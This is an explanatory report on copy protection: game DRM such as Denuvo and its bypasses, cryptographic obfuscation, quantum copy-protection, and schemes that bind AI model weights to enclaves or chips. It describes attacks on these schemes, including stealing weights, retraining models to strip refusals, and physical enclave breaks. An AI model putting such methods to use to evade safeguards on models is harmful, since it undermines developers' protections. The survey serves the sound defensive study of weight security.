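The first assumption does not cover how long an unlocked copy will take to appear, and for Denuvo this has varied widely. Tom's Hardware reports that crackers needed about a month to break the first version, and that an improved version then held for about a year and a half. In 2017 they were again releasing unlocked copies on the day a game was published. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two people were working on cracking Denuvo, and most protected games remained uncracked. Earlier locks also occasionally held for a long time. Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory, which used StarForce, lasted 424 days.

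Somebody eventually unlocked most of these games, which is consistent with the darknet argument because they had thousands or millions of buyers, but often only after they had stopped selling well. The assumption that somebody will unlock a game is probably right in the long run, but publishers earn most of their money in the short run. Biddle and colleagues recognised that makers also use locks to delay copying, but a conclusion based on perfect locks gives too little weight to delay.

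Copying can be possible but unpleasant, whereas the second assumption is that it is either possible or impossible. Some recent methods of running copied Denuvo games require users to switch off important security features of Windows. Popular repackers refused to carry games that needed this until the requirements became less drastic.

The argument explicitly covers only files sold to a mass market of practically anonymous users, and excludes military, industrial and personal secrets. It does not apply to a closed AI model while the weights stay on the developer's servers, since no customer receives a copy to unlock. It does apply to a model that a company installs on millions of phones. If someone stole a closed model and published the weights, the first assumption would no longer matter, and the other two would apply to anyone with enough hardware to run the model.

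### What a delay is worth

The economist William Volckmann measured the value of delaying cracks in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*. According to the games-industry website App2Top, he studied 86 Denuvo games released between September 2014 and December 2022 on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. He compared protected games that crackers broke at different times. Comparing games with and without Denuvo would have been misleading, because publishers tend to buy protection for the games they expect to sell best. In a passage quoted by TweakTown, he describes his method as exploiting "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked".

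He found that a game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less in total than it would have with its copy protection intact. The loss fell to 5% for a crack after six weeks and to nearly zero after twelve. According to another summary of the results, in heise online's *Games*, cracked games had 15% lower revenue on average over the first twelve weeks and 20% lower at the median.

Volckmann estimated these figures from Steam reviews and player counts because publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes. The timing of cracks is also not entirely random, because crackers choose what to work on and may prefer popular games. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study does not show how many customers refused to buy a game because of it. Still, a loss of about a fifth is far more plausible than figures from the ESA's method, which counts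 every download as a lost sale.

The results suggest that publishers should remove the lock once the main selling season is over, and heise online quotes Volckmann as saying that they could do so "with minimal losses". Removing it may also save them money, since some reports say that Denuvo charges by the month or for each activation. Many publishers already remove the lock. The studio IO Interactive took Denuvo out of 007 First Light two months after launch, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026). The game cost $200 million to make, so its first-copy cost is in the same range as that of training a leading AI model.

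### When selling without a lock pays

Digital rights management (DRM) is the usual name for locks on music, films and games. The four major record labels used DRM on the songs they sold online, then dropped it at different times in the late 2000s. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used these dates to estimate how DRM affected sales. She compared albums whose label had dropped DRM with albums whose label had not yet, which let her separate the effect of DRM from the general growth of online music.

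Zhang found that removing DRM from music raised digital sales by 10%. Sales of albums that sold relatively few copies rose by 30%, while top sellers did not benefit. One likely reason is that sharing helps people discover unfamiliar music, and the hits are already well known. The study covered 5,864 albums by 634 artists and accounted for release dates, genre and seasonal changes, according to Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*. The monthly sales data ran from January 1992 to June 2012, as Copyright Evidence's *Zhang (2012)* records.

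The labels could have removed DRM when they expected sales to rise, although it is hard to see why such timing would have helped only the less popular albums. The 10% gain from removing DRM is consistent with Volckmann's 20% loss from broken protection, because copy protection can raise sales only while there is no easy way around it. Anyone could copy the same songs from a CD, so DRM on downloads inconvenienced buyers without keeping the music off file-sharing networks. Denuvo often did keep a game off those networks during the weeks that mattered most for sales.

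Makers of business software had reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s. MicroPro stopped protecting its word processor WordStar 2000 from 1 February 1985, according to a dealer notice listed in the Computer History Museum's *WordStar 2000 general*. Ashton-Tate, maker of the database program dBASE, followed in August 1986. Lotus used disk locks until about 1987 and later replaced them with serial numbers.

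Disk locks sometimes failed on legitimate computers. *Floppy Copy Protection*, another discussion among collectors, notes that most of them needed direct access to the floppy controller, the chip that runs the disk drive. A lock that relied on one machine's exact timing might therefore stop working on a faster one. Early versions of 1-2-3 had this problem on IBM's PC AT, where the check failed even with the original disk. IBM's next machines, the PS/2 series, took smaller disks, and customers often had to remove a program's protection before they could move it to one.

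Large customers also objected. The US government had purchasing policies against copy protection, so Lotus sold it a special edition of 1-2-3 without the lock. Joe, a contributor to a mailing list about old computers, recalled in 2003 that Lotus dropped copy protection after losing a large government contract over it. He was writing long afterwards and was apparently wrong about which early versions had the lock, but the government edition makes it likely that large customers had some influence.

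Business software companies could also earn money from customer service. The Los Angeles Times' *Ashton-Tate Ends Copy Protection* reports that the company was ending free customer service at the same time. Its chief executive, Edward Esber, said it was adopting pricing and service policies similar to those of the mainframe business. A company that relies on a database needs help when something goes wrong, and the maker can refuse to help anyone without a licence. IBM had relied on its customers' need for support when it rejected technical locks in 1969. A game publisher has much less to withhold, because most players finish a game without asking for support.

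### What paying customers lose

Cracking a program removes its copy protection, so the protection mostly inconveniences people who paid. In one extreme case, buyers of the game Spore could install it only three times, while anyone who downloaded the cracked version could install it without limit. Customers filled the game's Amazon page with negative reviews, some complaining that they were "renting a broken game", and a class-action lawsuit followed.

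Denuvo limits how many machines a buyer can activate and periodically contacts its servers, which can cause trouble for people who change their hardware or have no connection. Many players also say it makes games stutter, which Denuvo denies. A buyer could lose a game if the company running its activation server closed or turned the server off. Publishers can prevent this by removing Denuvo in time, but nobody can force them to, and they may no longer exist when it becomes necessary.

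The publisher does not directly bear most of these burdens, so it will tend to underestimate them. Large customers for business software could demand an unlocked edition, but an individual player can only refuse to buy the game or wait until the lock is removed.

### Denuvo in 2026

Denuvo's best period ended in December 2025, when a group called MKDev demonstrated a way to run protected games without cracking them. MKDev used a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system and controls what the operating system can detect about the machine. The hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's checks and returns the results an authorised computer would produce, so the game's code needs almost none of the changes that a crack makes.

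Crackers defeated the protection on Resident Evil Requiem about an hour after its release, and on Pragmata two days before its release. By April 2026 the forum CrackWatch was reporting that crackers had broken or bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised stronger versions but said it would not move its software underneath Windows, where the hypervisor runs. One of the people releasing bypasses argued that Denuvo could never properly detect them without doing so.

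To use the bypass, people still have to turn off the Windows feature that blocks unapproved drivers, and then give a stranger's software complete control of the computer. This will deter cautious people, much as the immobiliser deterred occasional thieves. Volckmann's data end in 2022, so they cannot show how many sales publishers lose to such an awkward method.

Conventional cracks have none of these drawbacks, and they became more frequent. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, reports that voices38 released five in one day in September. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) adds that a second cracker, 0xZeOn, had returned and broken Far Cry 5, and that voices38 took about a month to crack Pragmata. Volckmann estimates that a crack after a month costs 5% to 20% of revenue, so Denuvo might still have saved the publisher some money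 if the bypass had not existed.

Denuvo then sued voices38 in California on 14 September 2026 over 26 games, under a US law against breaking digital locks. It did not know who voices38 was, and hoped that Reddit, Discord and Valve, which owns Steam, would have to provide identifying details. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026) quotes voices38's reply on Reddit: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal."

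The lawsuit had more effect on DenuvOwO, a group it did not name, than on voices38. TechSpot had described DenuvOwO as releasing tens of bypasses a day. Sobiraj (2026) reports in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that the group announced it was stopping after Irdeto asked the court for help in identifying voices38. But voices38 resumed in October with Atomfall and The Adventures of Elliot. Square Enix, which published the second game, removed Denuvo from it, according to PlayGround.ru's *Square Enix удалила защиту Denuvo из The Adventures of Elliot*.

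At least nine ESA members use Denuvo, so publishers evidently still see some value in it. It may recover, as it did after 2017 and 2019, but for now a publisher cannot count on getting the twelve weeks of protection it is paying for.

### Twelve weeks is too short for a dangerous model

Copy protection that fails after twelve weeks can still be a commercial success for a game, because few sales remain to protect by then. A stolen AI model can stay valuable and dangerous for much longer, so its developer could not safely drop the protection after twelve weeks, as game publishers do.

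When someone breaks its copy protection, Denuvo can also strengthen the protection on the next game. This protects new sales, which its customers mostly care about. An AI developer can likewise protect its next model better, but the stolen one would remain in use.

The record of uncracked games is also weak evidence of how well similar protection would work for model weights. For about five years, apparently only two people were working to crack Denuvo, and they had little to gain from it. A leading model could attract a rival company or a foreign intelligence service, which could pay a team of experts to work on it full time.

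## Whether a program can be made impossible to copy

Crackers defeat copy locks by studying a program while it runs. A better lock might withstand any amount of study, but it could not prevent copying of a program stored as ordinary bits, because a computer that reads each bit to run the program can also write the same bit somewhere else. Coladangelo, Majenz and Poremba (2020), in *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model*, call copy-protection "trivially impossible to achieve classically", meaning without quantum physics.

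Cryptographers have therefore tried instead to make programs that people can copy but not understand, and to store programs in quantum states, which nobody can duplicate.

### Hiding a program and preventing a second copy

Obfuscation means rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Denuvo's virtual machine is a practical example, but skilled crackers can decipher it. Cryptographers want a form of obfuscation that provably withstands any attacker with a realistic amount of computing power.

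Even perfect obfuscation would not stop copying, because a pirate could still duplicate the file. Ananth and La Placa (2020) point out in *Secure Software Leasing* that a pirate can also obfuscate the program again, without understanding it, to produce a version that looks different but does the same job.

Obfuscation would still help a maker whose program checks for a dongle or a particular chip. If pirates couldn't find the check in the code, they couldn't remove it and would have to duplicate the device instead, so the protection would depend on how hard that is. Perfect obfuscation might also keep someone who stole an AI model from retraining it to remove its refusals, but the thief could still run the model unchanged.

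### A program that no one can obfuscate

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001, that no method can perfectly obfuscate every program. The code of a perfectly obfuscated program, which they called a "virtual black box", lets its holder efficiently work out only what the holder could also work out by sending inputs to the program on a locked server and reading the outputs.

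Their proof constructs a program for which this is impossible:

1. Choose two secret random strings, α and β, each *k* bits long. Write a program C that returns β if its input is α, and returns zeros for any other input.
2. Write a program D that takes another program as its input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Otherwise D returns 0.
3. Suppose someone can only send inputs to C and D. If *k* is 128, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of α, so C will almost certainly return nothing but zeros. D will return nothing but zeros too, because the questioner would have to send it a program that turns α into β without knowing either string. The questioner cannot even tell C from a program that always returns zeros.
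4. Now suppose someone has the code of both programs. This person gives C to D as an input, and D returns 1. If C had been the program that always returns zeros, D would almost certainly have returned 0.
5. Obfuscating C and D does not help. The obfuscated C still turns α into β, and D tests nothing else.
6. Join C and D into a single program with a switch that selects one or the other. Anyone who has the code can separate the two and run D on C.

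The holder of the code has learned something that no one could learn just by querying the program. In a stronger version of the proof, the holder recovers the entire original program, including both secrets.

The last step is harder with circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length and the obfuscated C may be too long for D. Barak and colleagues solved this by having D supply α in encrypted form and compute on encrypted bits on request. The holder can then run C on α one operation at a time without seeing α. If the result decrypts to β, D reveals α.

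Nobody would want to buy this program, and Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". They ruled out a method that works for every program, but a method might still work for most useful ones. Restricting the method to neural networks would not be enough. Under common assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, they could build their counterexample as a simple neural network, with a few layers of units that each switch on when enough of their inputs are on. An AI developer would have to show that its own model lacks whatever makes these networks impossible to obfuscate.

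### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which has turned out to be achievable. It concerns pairs of programs that are the same size and give the same output for every input, such as one that calculates (*x* + 1)² and one that calculates *x*² + 2*x* + 1. iO rewrites either program so that nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of the two was the original. The program made from C and D is not a counterexample to iO, because every program that does the same job reveals the same secret.

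Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. But according to the history in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that efficient iO hides as much as any efficient obfuscation can.

Early candidates for iO relied on mathematical assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, instead used four assumptions with a long history in other work. One is that a large system of linear equations is hard to solve when each equation contains a small random error. If all four hold, iO exists for every program that a circuit of reasonable size can compute, including one that runs an AI model on a prompt of limited length.

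Indistinguishability obfuscation would take an impractical amount of computation. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) welcomed the theorem but called it "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. In one family of earlier constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew with the fifth power of the original's size, even after an improvement. At this rate, a program with a trillion parts would grow to about 10⁶⁰ parts, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

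A team called Machina iO, funded by the Ethereum Foundation, is trying to build a usable version of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a newsletter about an interview with the team, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table could list all its outputs. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) said that the team's implementation hid only a key inside the program rather than the whole program, and that its security settings might be too optimistic.

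PSE's 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of at least 64 input bits by the third quarter and listed the project as 10% complete. Sixty-four bits hold eight characters of text, while a one-page chatbot prompt needs about 24,000 bits.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) still calls indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) "far from practical". The paper estimates that its method speeds up one step of running an obfuscated program by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸, but that the whole run would still take more than 10³³ times as long as that step. If the step took a nanosecond, the run would last over a million times the age of the universe.

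### Storing a program in a quantum state

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩, or a combination of both. Suppose a machine could duplicate |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations act on each part of a combination separately, so if someone gave the machine an equal combination, the result would be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 → (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

Two true copies would instead be in the state

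(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2

According to the no-cloning theorem, no machine can copy every possible state of a qubit. Measuring the qubit and preparing another from the result does not work either, because the measurement yields only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the qubit's original combination of the two.

Around 1970 the physicist Stephen Wiesner proposed using this to make banknotes that nobody could forge. Each note would contain *n* photons in states known only to the bank. A forger's chance of producing an extra note that passed the bank's test would be at most (3/4)ⁿ, or about one in 3 trillion for 100 photons.

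A quantum banknote only has to pass a test, but a program also has to do something useful, repeatedly. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011), first presented in 2009, Aaronson asked whether a quantum state could let its owner calculate a function but not make a second state that did the same. The no-cloning theorem does not answer this question, because a pirate might turn one program into two different programs that both work.

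Cryptographers now define security with a game. A pirate receives the quantum program and splits it in any way he likes between two accomplices who cannot communicate. Each accomplice then receives an input and must give the program's output for it. The program is copy-protected if the accomplices cannot both succeed noticeably more often than they would without the program.

Aaronson proved that copy-protection is possible for any function that nobody can learn from its inputs and outputs, but he assumed a quantum oracle, an imaginary device that anyone can use but nobody can open. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (Aaronson, Liu and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with an oracle that computes an ordinary function. In this scheme, the customer receives a quantum token and two sealed boxes. The token can sign either 0 or 1, but writing down one signature destroys the ability to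 produce the other. One box returns a random mask when given an input and a signature on 0. The other box returns the program's output, scrambled with that mask, when given the same input and a signature on 1.

An honest customer needs both boxes but never writes a signature down. The customer's quantum computer passes the signature to the box in quantum form, reads only the box's answer, and then reverses the step to restore the token. Two accomplices cannot both run the program, because someone could then extract a written signature on 0 from one of them and a written signature on 1 from the other, which the token makes impossible.

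Nobody can make the sealed boxes, and the closest substitute is a pair of obfuscated programs. Quantum copy-protection of this kind would therefore require a quantum computer in addition to the overhead of obfuscation.

### Passwords and keys, but not models

Some functions cannot be copy-protected even though nobody can learn them by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Ananth and La Placa proved this by adapting a technique from Barak and colleagues. They constructed functions for which anyone with a working quantum program can extract an ordinary program and copy it. Their proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers and that a quantum computer can compute on encrypted data.

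"Secure Software Leasing" proposed a weaker protection of the same name. A pirate might still make a second copy of a program, but it would not run on the maker's official system. This could be enough for Microsoft, which mostly needs to stop people from selling pirated copies of Office that run on Windows. It would do little to protect a stolen AI model, because a thief can choose what system to run it on.

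Researchers have had more success with small programs built around a secret. Coladangelo and colleagues protected a password checker, which returns 1 for the right password and 0 for anything else. The seller hides a random string in a row of qubits, using the password to decide how to prepare each one. Only someone who measures the qubits according to the right password recovers the string. The proof guaranteed only that pirates would fail at least about once in 10,000 attempts, and it treated a standard cryptographic component as an oracle.

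Later schemes do not need oracles. *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (2023) lists constructions for protecting the keys used to sign or decrypt messages. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, August 2026) gave the first such scheme for password checkers that meets a natural definition of security. The scheme covers the case where both accomplices receive the same input, as they would when trying to decrypt the same television broadcast. But it assumes iO, so it is not practical either.

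When a product has many buyers, a pirate could also buy several copies and try to combine them. *More is Less* (2026) proves that a scheme can withstand a pirate who starts with any fixed number of copies, but again only with an oracle. Without an oracle, it is reasonable to guess that the scheme is secure, but there is no proof.

Encrypting a model's weights and copy-protecting the key would not protect the model, because once a customer had used the key, the decrypted weights would be ordinary bits that the customer could copy. The model itself would have to run inside the protected program on a quantum computer, and no existing machine has nearly enough capacity for that. Even the password checker of Coladangelo and colleagues needs a general-purpose quantum computer.

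### Learnable programs have no protection

Better hardware and cheaper obfuscation would leave one limit in place. If someone can learn a function from its inputs and outputs, no technique can copy-protect it. A program that multiplies any number by a secret number is an easy example. The customer enters 1, reads the secret number, and writes a new program. Aaronson calls such software "impossible to copy-protect for trivial reasons". Strictly speaking, the customer has made an imitation and not a copy, but it does everything the original did. (Barak and colleagues note that these functions are trivially easy to obfuscate, because the program someone learns by asking questions contains nothing that the answers did not already reveal.)

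Whether an AI model is learnable depends on how closely the imitation must match it. Nobody could expect to reproduce every response, because a developer could train the model to give a secret reply to one random 128-bit phrase, as program C does, and a questioner would almost certainly never find the phrase. But a rival who wants to sell a chatbot doesn't need that reply.

The theory also covers imperfect imitations. Aaronson and colleagues count a pirated program as working if it gives correct outputs for more than a chosen share of inputs. *More is Less* proves protection at a given accuracy only for functions that nobody can learn to a slightly lower accuracy. If someone can query a model and build an imitation that matches it on 85% of inputs, no barrier can keep pirates from having a program that good, but copy-protection might still keep them from having two programs that each match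 the model on 95%. The neural network trained on Stockfish's evaluations had a similar gap between imitation and original. For AI models, only experiments can show how large this gap is.

Theorists call a function learnable if the number of questions needed to learn it grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, even if paying for the answers would cost more than training a model from scratch. A learnable model might therefore be safe from imitation in practice, especially if the developer can charge for each answer and cut off suspicious customers. But a customer who owned an uncopyable program could question it for as long as the hardware lasted.

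Aaronson set aside solutions that depend on a server because he wanted programs that users could keep under their complete physical control. This requirement makes the problem hard. A developer that sells only API access does not have to meet it.

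## Tying a model to particular hardware

A developer can bind a model to particular hardware, so that anyone can copy the file but it works only on an approved machine. This uses an imperfect version, already sold by chipmakers, of the sealed boxes that the most general quantum copy-protection schemes need, which customers can use but never open. A dongle restricts ordinary software in a similar way, but a cracker can often remove the program's check for it. Binding usually encrypts the weights instead, so the model can't run until the machine obtains a key.

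Developers would mainly want to tie a model to particular hardware for customers who insist on running it on their own computers. Hospitals, law firms and banks, for example, may be unwilling to send confidential records to a developer's servers.

### How an encrypted model reaches the chip

The approved machine usually has a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, which is a part of a chip that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. Intel and AMD build enclaves into their server processors, and Nvidia has added a similar mode to its recent AI chips. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), an enclave lets one company run a chip, another secure it, and a third party control the data inside.

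Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, describe how a key server can control access to an encrypted model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain what happens inside the enclave. Together, the two accounts give the following sequence:

1. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the weights, stores the key on a key server, and gives the customer the encrypted file. The file could even sit on a public website. The developer has to trust whoever runs the key server.
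2. **Start-up.** The customer's machine starts a virtual machine inside the processor's enclave, and the processor calculates a short code, called a measurement, from the software it has loaded. The developer has to trust Intel or AMD to have built an enclave that the customer's own operating system cannot read or alter.
3. **Attestation.** The processor signs the measurement with a key that its maker vouches for, and the AI chip produces a signed report of its own. The developer has to trust the chipmakers to keep their signing keys secret and to certify only genuine chips.
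4. **Key release.** The key server checks the signatures and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key over an encrypted connection. The developer also has to trust the approved software, because a program with a flaw that leaks the weights would still pass.
5. **Decryption and use.** Software inside the enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted link. From now on, the developer has to trust the chips to keep the weights hidden while they work.

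Attestation does not yet cover everything in a large server. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which exchange data through shared switches. The machine's owner runs the software that controls those switches, and the signed evidence does not show which version is running or how the owner has configured it.

Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a computer run a model without ever decrypting it, so nobody would have to trust the chip. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can make calculations up to 10,000 times slower. Zhu and colleagues cite a test in which a model with only about 100 million weights took several minutes for a single pass.

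### Encryption without an enclave

CryptoTensors is a file format that encrypts each table of weights with its own key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The format itself needs no special hardware. Zhu and colleagues tested it on six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights. In Transformers, a widely used software library, the largest model took 108 seconds to load when encrypted, compared with 21 unencrypted. In vLLM, a program for serving models, it took 112 seconds instead of 8. The paper gives an average slowdown of about eight times for vLLM, but its measurements range from 6 to 20 times. Most of the delay comes from copying data within the computer's memory, and little from decryption, so better code could probably reduce it.

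Once loaded, the models produced text at nearly their normal speed, because their weights had already been decrypted. The weights then stay in ordinary memory, where someone who controls the machine can read them. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file but not the keys, such as a thief who intercepts the file on its way to a customer. This assumption doesn't cover a customer who wants to keep an unlocked copy. The developer can guard against such a customer by attaching a rule to the file that allows the key server to release the master key only to a machine with a suitable attestation report. CryptoTensors then handles the encryption and the key, while an enclave protects the weights in use.

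*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a licence tied to a single device. When a customer registers a computer, its security hardware sends an attestation report to the developer's licensing server. The server replies with a decryption key that only that computer's hardware can unlock. The encrypted weights would be unusable on another computer, even if the licence were moved with them. The paper reports no tests of this scheme, and Vinjam has applied for patents on several parts of the wider design.

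How well such a licence would work depends on the security hardware. The proposal allows either Intel's enclaves, which can run whole programs, or the TPM, a small security chip found in many ordinary PCs. A TPM can protect a key but is far too weak to run a language model, so the computer would have to put the decrypted weights in ordinary memory, where a determined customer could copy them.

### Withholding part of the model on phones

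Encrypting a whole model is awkward on a phone because the phone has little memory and would have to decrypt everything before use. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a project that began at Samsung, instead withholds a small but important part of the weights.

A table of weights is mathematically a sum of simple patterns, and the strongest few matter far more than the rest. LoREnc removes the four strongest patterns from each table and puts what remains on the phone. It moves the missing patterns into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that suits the model to a particular task. The strongest part of that combined adapter becomes the key, which the phone keeps in its enclave. An authorised phone adds the pieces together as it runs the model:

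*stripped weights + encrypted adapter + key = original weights + original adapter*

Ahn and colleagues tested this mainly on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the key, its images almost exactly matched the original model's. Without it, the images were meaningless, and a score for how well they matched their descriptions fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Without the key, the text model GPT-2 could only repeat a fragment of a sentence.

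Ahn and colleagues then retrained the stripped image model on 100,000 examples, as an attacker might, and its score rose to 0.231. They say this is still far below the original, but the attacker has recovered about three-quarters of the loss after going through the examples only once. LoREnc does improve on an older method, NNSplitter, which an attacker could undo completely with 1,000 examples. On a commercial smartphone, LoREnc added only 0.2% to the running time, although the phone had too little memory to run more than the middle section of the model's main network.

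Many models on phones have had weaker protection than this. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a large-scale 2021 study by Sun and others, showed how poorly mobile apps protected their models. In 2024, Ren and others introduced DeMistify, a method for identifying in-app models that outsiders could steal and reuse. Ahn and colleagues cite both as evidence that stealing models from devices is practical at scale, as one would expect from the darknet argument. But most of these models are much smaller and cheaper to make than a leading chatbot, so their developers had less reason to protect them.

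### Building the key or the weights into a chip

In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose putting a secret order in the accelerator, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. They alter the weights so that the model works only if the chip rearranges certain intermediate values into that order. The values are in groups of 16, and each group has about 21 trillion possible orders. The smallest version they tested had 16 such groups.

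LLA rearranges values that strongly affect the model's outliers, the few abnormally large numbers on which its performance depends. Rearranging values at random would do little damage, because a large model tolerates many small errors. LLA then blends the selected values together, so an attacker who finds the right place for only a few of them cannot restore most of the performance.

Li and colleagues locked four models with 4 billion to 8 billion weights, and all four became unusable without the right key. They also tried to recover the key by comparing a locked model's answers with those of a working one. Their attacks put at most 86% of the protected values back in the right place when there were 256 of them, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. However, each attempt lasted no more than two hours on a workstation with a single graphics card, and a rival company or a state could use far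 more computing power.

The lock is estimated to add less than 0.1% to the arithmetic for a key of 7,168 bits. But the experiments used an ordinary graphics card, so they do not show how fast or reliable a real accelerator with the lock would be. A developer would also have to persuade a chipmaker to build one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could use distillation to train a replacement for the locked part, which lies within one of the model's many blocks. Another weakness is that every accelerator running the same file needs the same key. Someone who extracted the key from one chip could build the correct order into the weights, which would produce an ordinary model that runs on any suitable hardware.

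A chipmaker could go further and build the weights into the circuits. The customer would receive a chip and no file, and a copier would have to read billions of numbers out of the silicon. Replicating a model would cost money for each unit, as it does with a car, because every copy would have to be made in a factory. But the developer could not correct or improve the model without manufacturing new chips, which is a serious drawback for a product that may lose most of its commercial value within a year or two. Anyone who read out the weights could also save them in an ordinary file.

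### Locks against retraining

Some researchers use the word "locking" for a different kind of protection. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes DLR-Lock, a method developed at Apple for models with published weights. Anyone can still copy and run a locked model. The lock only makes the model more expensive to retrain, for instance to remove its refusals.

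A computer running a model can discard most intermediate results, but one training it has to keep or recalculate them to work out how to adjust each weight. DLR-Lock exploits this difference by replacing certain parts of the model with chains of about 140 to 150 thin layers, which give nearly the same output but add many more intermediate results to keep or recalculate during training.

In a test on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, retraining the locked version to a given quality took at least 6.4 times as much computing as retraining the original. The lock also reduced the model's score on a broad test of knowledge from 40.3% to 36.8%. Retraining usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did, so a serious attacker could probably afford six times as much. Sakamoto and colleagues also found that an attacker could convert the model back to its usual form for roughly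 what the developer had spent on locking it. The attacker could then publish the unlocked version for everyone else to use.

### What an enclave costs in speed

Measurements of how much an enclave slows a language model vary widely. The table shows the loss of throughput (the amount of text a machine produces in a given time) measured by Chrapek and colleagues, Asad and Grunseid, and Yin and Wang.

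| Hardware and software | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor | 5–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Two Intel processors working together, with Intel's newer type of enclave | 12–24% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One Nvidia H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One Nvidia B200, standard software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four or eight Nvidia B200s, adjusted software | 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
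| Nvidia B300, various set-ups | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

Much of the variation comes from software. The AI chip itself calculates at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes from encrypting everything that passes between the processor and the AI chip. Data sent by a single program moved at about a fifth of its normal speed.

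Confidential mode most slows programs that send many small instructions. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer in this mode. A simulated step of text generation, which needed 181 instructions, took 2.4 times as long as usual, but only 4% longer when they bundled the instructions into a single package. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing one setting. They also rewrote the software that loads a model, which cut the loading time for a model with 120 billion weights from 287 seconds to 8.4.

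The loss also depends on the size of the job. Chrapek and colleagues found that the loss on the H100 shrank when the chip handled more requests at once or longer inputs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same for the H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the loss varied less, and that a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests inside the enclave than outside it.

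Eight data-centre chips cost about $280,000 a year at the rent assumed earlier for a one-terabyte model. To produce the same amount of text, a 3% loss would add about $9,000 a year, and a 27% loss over $100,000. The lower figure is plausible for a developer with good engineers, but a customer who installs standard software could be closer to the higher one. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala, so both pairs have some interest in showing that enclaves are affordable. Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. Still, even the worst loss in the table is tiny compared with the slowdown from homomorphic encryption.

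### Who can open an enclave

Enclaves protect weights much better from other software on the machine than from a person who can open the case. University researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves in 2025. Intel attributes one, WireTap, to Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and another, Battering RAM, to KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM required a device that cost about $50, and that its discoverers confirmed no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

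Those two attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. In October 2025, the team from Georgia Tech and Purdue announced TEE.fail, which works on newer servers from Intel and AMD. Computer hobbyists could carry it out with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor's enclave. A key server could therefore release a key to a machine where it would not stay secret.

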